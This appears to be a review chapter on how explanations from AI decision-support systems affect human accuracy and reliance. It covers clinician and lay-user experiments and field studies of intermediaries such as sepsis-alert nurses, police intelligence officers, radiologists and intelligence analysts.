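*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

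Each clinician judged two cases alone and then six with a model's ratings. A standard model rated three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased rated the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings without heat maps. The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
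|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost by using the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a useful effect, but even at the top of the interval, clinicians would still have done about four points worse than with no model.

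*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps showed the problem by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To benefit, a clinician would have had to notice that the map highlighted bone, conclude that the rating was worthless and then diagnose the patient herself. Even then, she would only have been as accurate as she was without the model.

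Taken at face value, the table implies that a hospital using the model with heat maps would gain overall if the bias affected fewer than about a third of its cases. Without heat maps, the limit would be about a fifth. Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide, but they show why a hospital needs to know how often its model is wrong before it can judge whether explanations are worth having.

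People also follow bad advice from other people. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice that physicians received about chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it had. This was true even for radiologists, who rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI.

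### Two kinds of explanation for a chest X-ray

In another experiment, 220 American physicians received eight chest X-rays and advice from a fictitious program called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six cases and wrong for two. One of the two factors varied was the form of the explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a good program, so the results don't depend on the flaws of any particular saliency method.

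When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a small difference that could easily be chance because there were few such cases. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds compared with 23, and agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may have improved accuracy simply by making physicians agree more readily with a program that was usually right.

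The benefit also depended on who received the advice. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the program's stated confidence was low, and helped other physicians only if it was high. Physicians did not rate the advice as significantly more useful with either kind of explanation, so a hospital that chose between the two by asking its staff could easily miss the difference in accuracy.

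The experiment has no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. It also doesn't record how physicians would have diagnosed the same X-rays on their own, and some would have got the difficult ones wrong anyway.

### Differences between clinicians

Explanations can have opposite effects on different people, and an average may not show this. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. They judged 65 images without help, then at least a day later with a model's estimates, and at least a day after that with both estimates and explanations.

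The model was a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images and bases its estimate on the similarities. The explanation shows a few of these matches, with heat maps. For example, a sonographer might see that the model estimated a fetus's age at 30 weeks because a region of the head resembles one in a 30-week training scan.

The clinicians' estimates were off by an average of 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

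Six of the ten became more accurate when they got explanations and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One clinician wrote that the explanations improved her trust and understanding. Another lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its predictions, and her error grew by 4.4 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had generally improved, but a hospital could not use those later opinions to decide in advance who should get explanations.

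With ten participants, these patterns are suggestive at best. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the changes. Sonographers also normally measure the head instead of judging its age by eye, which probably made them more willing to defer to the model than in their own work.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks. People who saw a model's assessment and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. But most of this gain comes from the assessment. People who saw both did better than people who saw the assessment alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 54th percentile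 of that group.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the second comparison, which involved 7,706 participants, the estimated benefit was larger in studies with weaker methods: 0.28 where Haag rated the risk of bias as high, 0.11 where there were some concerns, and 0.05 where the risk was low. The last figure is not statistically significant. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or set of examples) made no significant difference.

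*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they were given a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

A pooled accuracy figure can't show whether explanations have no effect or two effects that nearly cancel out. In the invented experiment, for example, people who received explanations accepted more correct advice and more wrong advice. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) provides some evidence of over-reliance, since radiology experts trusted a wrong prediction more when it came with an explanation, but the study included only six experts.

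### Written explanations

Language models give reasons in ordinary language, but few people can check those reasons. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

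The researchers used the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the participants' estimates. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that their explanations did not convey.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind stated only how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty. A lender may likewise find a page of reasons more convincing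 than a sentence without being any better at telling whether the model is right.

Steyvers and colleagues picked out responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. People judged the reliability of these answers better, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on about 39% of those questions.

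The models in these experiments are now old, and the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. People who use current models see fewer wrong answers, but they haven't necessarily become better at noticing them.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the experiment, 228 experienced evaluators screened real entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

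The recommendation alone improved the evaluators' decisions. When it came with a rationale, they followed the model more often, but their decisions did not improve. They became especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, even when an expert panel had wanted to advance it. The researchers think the evaluators relied on the persuasive text instead of doing their own checking. The panel's opinion is an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. Still, applicants for grants or jobs are in much the same position as these entrants, and a fluent rationale could make a wrong rejection harder to overturn.

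The format of the text seems to matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 physicians into four groups for a set of radiology cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). One group had no help, and the others received a language model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the physicians with step-by-step reasoning made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on the model more appropriately. Those with a list of diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Each group had only 23 to 30 physicians, so the ranking could change in a larger trial.

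### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld offer an account that fits many of these seemingly contradictory results. They argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they help a person verify the model's answer, and that an accurate description of how the model reached that answer is not enough.

The main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, which can take a long search. A model answers yes. With no explanation, she must trust it or solve the maze herself. If the model draws a route, she can trace it in seconds and accept the answer if the route is open. If the route runs through a wall, she solves the maze herself, because one bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists.

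When checking is this easy, even a poor model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, and a model that is right only 10% of the time but always lets her tell whether it is right. She accepts its correct answers and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy becomes

$$0.1+0.9\times0.8=0.82$$

The same type of explanation can let people verify an answer in one task but not in another. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but a few highlighted words of praise are not enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

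Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did just as well with the model's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, after the results were known.

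Many important assessments can't be checked when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will re-offend or a borrower will default. At best, an explanation reveals an obvious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on something outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians explanations that revealed such flaws, without clear benefit. A model can also give a wrong answer for a plausible reason, and a reader who notices a bad reason may reject a correct answer.

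Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. If someone solves a puzzle by intuition and then writes a proof, the proof doesn't describe how she solved it, but others can check it. An explanation that can be checked may be enough for the person relying on an assessment, but the person assessed may also want to know about influences the explanation doesn't mention, such as her surname.

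### Studies in which explanations helped

Several of the positive results are weak evidence against the verification argument. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but the study included only correct advice, so anything that made people more likely to follow it would have raised accuracy. The benefit reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* is also limited to correct advice, as the title indicates.

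In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) explained a model's diagnoses of collapsed lungs to medical experts by showing them selected examples. The experts approved the model's diagnosis more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This is desirable, but experts who can read X-rays should manage it to some extent without any explanation.

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. Explanations were associated with more accurate final judgments, even after the analysis controlled for whether the model was right. Those judgments were majority votes, however, so the result may not hold for a patient who reads a report alone.

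*Knowing (Not) to Know* presents a stronger challenge. In two experiments, experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to a model. Those who had first received an explanation of how the model makes predictions in general judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The explanation helped mainly when it showed that the model's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence. They didn't have to verify a particular answer to benefit. Fok and Weld's argument concerns people who receive advice on each case and then decide, so the experiments don't refute it, but they show another way explanations can help.

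People may also learn from results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and separated those in which participants learned the right answer after each case from those in which they did not. When participants got this feedback as well as explanations, people and models together tended to outperform either alone. Results were clearly worse when participants got explanations without feedback. The experiments differed in other ways, so feedback may not fully explain the difference. Feedback is hard to get in many jobs. A lender never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a risk score was right.

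The verification argument also has a limit, because people may not check advice even when an explanation lets them. A physician can check a box on an X-ray by looking inside it for the fracture or collapsed lung. Yet the physicians who received boxes from ChestAId spent less time looking at the advice and did no better when it was wrong.

### Asking people to judge first

Making people commit to an answer before they see the model's can get them to think for themselves. Fok and Weld note that people who see an explanation before forming their own view can become anchored to the model's answer. Having people judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of measures designed to interrupt quick agreement. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

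It makes people spend more time and effort on each case and may make them like the system less. Fok and Weld expect these drawbacks to be smaller when explanations are easy to verify, because such explanations take less work to engage with.

A quick look before the advice arrives is probably not enough to protect people from wrong advice. ChestAId's users had to open each X-ray and indicate that they were ready before they saw the advice, but they did not have to enter a diagnosis. They still misdiagnosed about three quarters of the cases in which the advice was wrong. Because they had not recorded a first diagnosis, nobody can tell how many changed their minds.

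The sonographers did record their first estimates, so Nicolson and colleagues could measure how far the model moved them:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

A sonographer who first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170 and settles on 163 has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 when the sonographers saw only the model's estimates. It was 0.71 when they also saw explanations, which was not a significant change.

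Her move towards the model's estimate was appropriate if the true age is 165 days, because the model was closer than she was. If the true age is 152 days, she was closer, and the move counts as over-reliance even though she had no way of knowing. By this standard, the sonographers relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. At the final stage, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. Making people commit to a first answer might increase this under-reliance if they then feel bound to defend that answer, so tests of such a rule should measure under-reliance too.

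Fok and Weld also discuss a system that would present evidence for and against several options without recommending one, so the person would have to weigh them. Spitzer and colleagues' results give some reason for caution, since physicians followed wrong suggestions more often when the model listed several diagnoses. A list of diagnoses is not the same as balanced evidence, but offering people more options evidently doesn't guarantee that they will think more carefully.

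*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes training sessions, held before the first case, that help people understand the model and their own strengths at the task. These sessions would take less time per case than requiring people to give their own answer first, but people would have to remember the training when the model gave a wrong assessment.

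A recorded first judgment can also help a person who contests the decision. If the lender wrote "approve" before seeing the model's score and "refuse" afterwards, the applicant has good reason to ask why the lender changed her mind.

### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments last minutes or hours. Nicolson and colleagues point out that their experiment captured only immediate reactions, whereas a clinician may use a system for months or years. Over that time, the clinician might learn which explanations to ignore, or stop reading them after a hundred correct assessments. Participants were also less comfortable with using such a model in their practice after the study than before it, but a short experiment can't show whether that would last.

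Errors are also unrealistically frequent in these experiments. Half of the model-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came with a biased model, and a quarter of ChestAId's advice was wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure over-reliance because each person sees only a few cases. If a hospital's program errs once in fifty cases, physicians may be less alert when an error occurs. Over-reliance could then be higher than in the laboratory, even if the total number of mistakes is lower.

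A physician reading a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong assessment. But she has no other patients waiting, and a mistake harms nobody. These differences could have opposite effects, so it isn't obvious whether explanations would help more or less in practice.

Most of the experiments also give the explanation to the person who makes the decision, rather than to an intermediary who advises that person. Even measuring precisely how a heat map affects a radiologist's accuracy would not show how much the treating physician learns of her doubts about the model.

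## Field studies of people who pass assessments on

In many workplaces, one person sees a model's assessment and passes it to someone else, who acts on it. Researchers have followed these intermediaries for months at a time and seen things that short experiments leave out, such as a nurse working out the best moment to phone a busy doctor. The researchers mostly can't tell whether decisions improved, because nobody knows how the same cases would have gone without the model.

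### Nurses who phone in a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down the organs, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. It is hard to diagnose because no single test confirms it and experts who review the same case often disagree. In November 2018, the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch to catch sepsis early. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) describe how the system worked. They built it themselves, so this is an insiders' account, but it also draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, and an independently funded anthropologist took part.

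Every hour, the model reads each patient's record, including past illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results, and scores the risk that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A patient who scores above 60% appears on a tablet as a red card. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria, and those patients appear as black cards. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team carries the tablet and phones the emergency physician about every red or black card. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse uses the tablet to check that each step of the treatment happens on time.

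The nurse's job was partly to protect physicians from alarms. An earlier warning system at Duke had sent pop-ups straight to frontline staff, more than 100 a day for some patients, and the staff cancelled 86% of them. Sepsis Watch raised far fewer alarms. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues counted about 14 patients a day who met the criteria and 7 at high risk in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Most red cards were still false alarms. At the 60% threshold, the model was right about one patient in five, or one or two of the day's seven. A nurse who took a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk, though she was instructed to give the physician only the risk category.

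A nurse read the system's assessments on a tablet and phoned the physicians, who never saw the tablet and had seldom worked with the nurse before. Some of them wanted to know why the system had picked this patient. The nurse could see the risk category and recent test results but no reasons. The developers had warned in a one-page fact sheet for staff that the model gave no rationale for high scores. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

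So the nurses began looking for answers in the patient's chart before calling the physician, to be ready for questions. The designers had not planned for this. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, the nurses also timed their calls to suit physicians' schedules and saved up several patients for one call to interrupt less. Data & Society, a research institute that studied the project, calls this repair work and describes it as often hidden and undervalued.

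The physician therefore heard mostly the nurse's own case for sepsis. This was a kind of post-hoc explanation, but nothing tied it to the model's computation. The nurse might mention a fever and a fast pulse when the model had scored the patient on something else. That may not matter much when the physician can check the fever and pulse herself. It matters more when the chart looks unremarkable, because the nurse then has little to offer and the physician will probably dismiss the alert, even though a correct early warning would be most useful for these patients.

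### Trust without an explanation of the model

Sendak and colleagues argue that clinicians can trust a model without an explanation of its outputs. Doctors rely every day on blood tests whose workings they couldn't describe, because they know how often the tests are wrong and regulators make sure the tests are reliable. Nobody fully understands how sepsis develops either. The recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause, so knowing why the model raised a sepsis alert might change little.

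The team offered evidence that the system worked at Duke rather than explanations. They trained the model on the hospital's own patients, about 42,000 inpatient stays according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. They ran it silently for three months before the launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. They also presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. This approach suited the audience, since *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) found that numbers and trends convinced hospital managers, while frontline clinicians wanted to hear about particular patients. The team estimates that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

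This is a good argument for trusting the model in general, but a weaker one for acting on a single alert. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that clinicians should be able to understand how a model reaches a recommendation so they can decide whether to change their own judgement. The design of Sepsis Watch supports this view, because the model's inputs include things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a lactate test. A red card may therefore partly reflect the physician's own suspicion, and she would be wrong to treat it as an independent second opinion. Physicians need to be warned about this, which doesn't require examining the network's internals.

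Sendak and colleagues concede that clinical decisions still require a justification even if model outputs don't, and that getting from a model's output to a justified decision takes a lot of work. At Duke, nurses did much of that work.

It is unclear whether patients did better. The team planned to compare the months before and after the launch, but Sendak and colleagues published figures only for the months before. In that period, 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. The fact sheet says the system improved compliance with treatment guidelines but gives no figures. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, also credits the system with improvements, but the percentages it quotes are from before the launch. The review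 mentions a further test of the model on 205,005 visits at another health system, but that test measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether patients benefit.

The closest thing to evidence on outcomes comes from a study of a different model. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares two emergency departments before and after they introduced a deep-learning sepsis alert. Compliance with treatment guidelines rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 points. The researchers believed they were the first to show such improvements with a deep-learning model in live use, so Duke had presumably published no such result by then. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes at those hospitals over the same period.

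### Police officers who select crime predictions

Intermediaries in the Dutch police had far more freedom than the nurses at Duke, who had to pass on every alert. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes how the intermediaries used this freedom. The study covers 23 months in a large Dutch city. Waardenburg observed the police for 410 hours, including 90 briefings, and the researchers held 18 formal interviews.

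The Dutch police introduced their Criminal Anticipation System in 2013, and by 2018 it had spread to stations across the country. It divides a city into squares of 125 by 125 metres, predicts the chance of crime in each square for every four-hour block, and shows police the results as a heat map. The 2018 paper describes the model as a logistic regression with 50 variables, such as recent crimes nearby, family incomes and the distance to the nearest known burglar. A logistic regression multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It has no hidden layers, so what happened next did not depend on deep learning. Anyone with the weights and the data could list what raised a particular square's score.

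The system's developer doubted that patrol officers would bother to interpret a heat map. The police gave that job to a low-status back-office group that had previously gathered files for managers and detectives, and renamed its members intelligence officers. They were supposed to add some context to the predictions and explain them in terms patrol officers would accept.

The intelligence officers could see maps and graphs but not which variables had produced a hotspot. Some of the output made no sense, with hotspots regularly covering entire districts and car break-ins predicted in places where cars weren't allowed. A list of each variable's contribution might have explained some of this, although Lipton's example of vaccination and flu shows that weights can mislead. The officers' difficulty was at least partly organisational, since the police had built the model in-house and someone there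 could have produced such a list.

Without it, the officers used their own judgement. In November 2017, one of them had four burglary hotspots to choose from, two familiar and two that had never come up before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places. Intelligence officers also searched other databases for suspects who might fit a hotspot. They put everything on a single briefing slide, which gave the impression that it all came from the algorithm.

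One such slide, in June 2018, named a man to watch in connection with a predicted rise in nuisance. Several patrol officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for nuisance was ridiculous. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there was surely a reasonable link. In fact, an intelligence officer had found the man in a police database and added him by hand.

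Waardenburg and colleagues call the overall effect paradoxical because patrol officers believed more and more in the algorithm even as the advice came to depend more on human judgement. One officer was impressed that the algorithm used so many variables and called it a monster. Another preferred it to the advice of the local neighbourhood officer, because that officer might have his own agenda. Intelligence officers also gained influence over the weekly task lists for patrols, which neighbourhood officers had previously written.

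*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, which extends the fieldwork to 31 months, describes the change in three stages. The intelligence officers began as messengers, became interpreters, and ended up as curators, who replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements.

A researcher watched the intelligence officers work, so the evidence of what they did is strong. The evidence that patrol officers' trust grew is weaker, because it comes from what they said in interviews and at briefings in one city, and nobody had measured their trust at the start.

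The man on the slide shows why audits of AI should include the work practices around it, as Waardenburg (2021) recommends in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*. An auditor could test the model on every square in the city and learn nothing about him, because the model predicts only places and times. A perfectly faithful explanation of the hotspot would not mention him either. She would have to compare the slide with the heat map, notice that his name appeared only on the slide, and ask who had put it there.

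### Radiologists who check a tool's marks

Intelligence officers had no independent way to predict burglaries. A radiologist, however, can read a scan without help, and if she uses an AI tool, she passes on a diagnosis that combines the tool's assessment with her own.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, observing them for more than 500 hours over ten months and documenting over 1,000 diagnoses. Each radiologist formed an opinion from the images, looked at the tool's output and then wrote the final report. The three departments used different tools. All were neural networks with good published results, and their output included no reasons.

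| Diagnosis | What the tool showed | What the radiologists found hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles on suspected nodules in a CT scan | Finding every nodule |
| Breast cancer | Shapes on suspected areas of a mammogram | Deciding whether an abnormality was malignant |
| Bone age | An age, already filled in on the report | Not much, since they considered the task simple |

In every department, the tool's output conflicted with the radiologist's judgement in most of the cases the researchers observed, and this made radiologists less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the outputs in their final judgements. The others mostly ignored the tool or accepted its output without much thought.

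A CT scan of the lungs is a stack of thin images that may contain hundreds of small white circles, most of them normal tissue or bone. When the tool marked one that a radiologist had passed over, she could scroll through the neighbouring images to see whether it continued, as a blood vessel does, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule does. In one case the tool marked three spots that the radiologist had not flagged. He examined each one, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The lung radiologists thought these checks were worth the time. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, one of them set the scan aside and phoned a technician to ask for the results.

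The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on most of them. Their tool marked many areas that they had already seen and judged harmless. The marks were also little help with their hardest question, whether an abnormality was cancer, which they had to answer by weighing earlier scans, family history and much else. The tool couldn't reassure them about a worrying area either. One radiologist explained that you couldn't skip the biopsy just because the tool hadn't marked the area.

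The bone-age tool gave one number for a whole hand. A radiologist who arrived at a different number could not tell whether the tool had relied on the fingers or the wrist, so she did not know which part to look at again.

These findings fit Fok and Weld's argument that people do better with a model when they can verify its answer. A radiologist can check a circle on a lung scan without knowing why the tool drew it. But the departments also differed in their workload and in how many useless marks they had to tolerate, and three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. Still, the lung department counts against the idea that professionals will only use a tool that comes with explanations.

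The researchers observed radiologists but not the physicians who received their reports. The study therefore can't show whether a physician knew that the tool was the first to mark a nodule in the report, or that the radiologist had overruled another of its marks.

### Analysts who brief senior officials

Warnings can get lost between an expert and a decision-maker even when no AI is involved. In 2004, Lord Butler's official British review found that several key intelligence judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect how limited the underlying intelligence was. British analysts now have standard terms for how probable something is and how confident they are.

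Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, examine how intelligence analysts should pass on intelligence that comes partly from AI. They did the study at CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Thirty people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials, took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials then took part in an exercise about election security, in which they responded to assessments based on the outputs of a fictitious classifier. Interviews, focus groups and a simulation provide weaker evidence than months of observation, and Hughes and colleagues warn that officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

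The officials questioned the classifier much harder than they usually would other sources. They trusted its output more when intelligence that a person could interpret supported it. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could determine the cause. They would start an investigation based on an AI output, but would not take high-stakes action on that alone. They considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and several wanted a formal scheme for approving models.

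Asking for corroboration is sensible if the second source is independent of the first. Suppose the classifier flags a group of social media accounts as foreign, and an analyst finds a private company's report that agrees. If the company used a similar classifier, the two sources together provide little more evidence than one. Hughes and colleagues mention the related risk that uncertainty compounds when one model's output becomes another's input.

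In their scheme, the analyst remains responsible for a model's technical limits. She should have access to its error rates and information about where its training data came from. She reduces these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. The rating influences the standard wording that the minister reads in the assessment.

Assessments can lose a lot of information when people pass them on. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 accounts, ten of which a foreign state controls. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 50 of the others. It is right about 949 accounts, so the analyst can truthfully call it 95% accurate. But only nine of the 59 accounts it flagged, about 15%, are foreign-controlled. An official deciding whether to expose a flagged account needs the 15% figure, and hearing only "95% accurate" will badly mislead her.

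Hughes and colleagues propose layered explanations and short, optional expert briefings before major decisions. Anyone should be able to understand the main assessment, and readers with more expertise could ask for more about the model's performance and limits, perhaps in a technical annex. The exercise showed why one level of detail won't suit everybody. Some officials demanded far more information about the classifier, while another felt too ignorant about AI to make any decision. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation and left the others out of parts of it.

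Splitting the report into a main text and an annex would probably help, but an official has to know enough to ask for the annex, and one who thinks that 95% accuracy settles the matter won't. The analyst therefore has to put the crucial point in the main text, in plain words, e.g. "most of the flagged accounts are probably not foreign."

The participants were less keen on detail about the use of AI itself, and generally agreed that a final report need only mention that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues think even this is unnecessary when AI's role was peripheral. They recommend that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, write guidance on when to disclose the use of AI and how to word its limitations.

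### How much an intermediary can change

These intermediaries differed greatly in what they could do about an assessment they doubted. The last row describes a proposal by Hughes and colleagues, and the other rows describe what researchers observed.

| Intermediary | What she could do with a doubtful assessment | What the relying person could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response nurse | Report it anyway, with details from the chart | The alert and the nurse's account of the patient |
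| Police intelligence officer | Leave it off the slide | Nothing |
| Radiologist | Overrule it | The radiologist's final report |
| Intelligence analyst | Give it less weight | A confidence rating, with technical details on request |

The nurses came closest to being translators. They chose how and when to report alerts, but they had to report every one, so physicians had a chance to learn how often the alerts were wrong. They may have done so, since Sendak and colleagues think that clinicians trusted the model too much at first and adjusted over time, which a one-hour experiment could not have revealed. Dutch patrol officers, by contrast, never saw the hotspots that the intelligence officers left out, so they couldn't tell whether the predictions were bad or the intelligence officers had chosen badly among them.

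Intermediaries sometimes have to filter assessments, as when a heat map marks a whole district, but filtering makes the results hard to interpret. In the before-and-after sepsis study, nurses reported notifying a clinician in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. The calls may have sped up treatment, or nurses may have called about the most obviously ill patients, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Intermediaries who filter assessments should at least keep a record of the ones they hold back.

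A second judge is most useful when she forms her opinion independently. The radiologists had to reach a view before they looked at the tool's. The nurses opened the chart only after an alert had told them what to look for, and someone who searches a sick patient's chart for signs of sepsis will often find some. When a nurse then phones the physician, she and the alert may seem to be two sources that agree independently, even though the alert influenced her opinion. She could reduce this problem by also telling the physician which findings in the chart count against sepsis.

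In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar call for a clear separation of roles in radiology, rather than having a human check the machine. Rajpurkar thinks the field is stuck between distrusting AI and depending on it. That describes the breast and bone-age departments fairly well, but not the lung department, where leaving the scans to the tool would lose the checks that the radiologists made.

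A simpler remedy is to remove intermediaries. At first, Duke's rapid response nurses phoned the nurse in charge of emergency admissions about unfinished treatments, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team soon had them phone the bedside nurse directly, because the information needed to reach the people treating the patient.

### Whether the intermediary gets it right

The lung radiologists felt more certain of their diagnoses after checking the tool's marks, but watching them work cannot show whether they missed fewer cancers. An observer in the reading room sees the tool's output and what the radiologist reported. To find out whether fewer cancers were missed, researchers would also need to record what the physician did about the report and what the patient turned out to have.

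Whether an assessment was correct is often the hardest thing to find out, and acting on the assessment can obscure the answer. If a physician gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, either the treatment worked or the alert was false. A night without burglaries in a patrolled hotspot may mean that the patrol deterred burglars or that the prediction was wrong. Sendak and colleagues expect this to complicate retraining as well, because the system's alerts affect the records from which a new version would learn.

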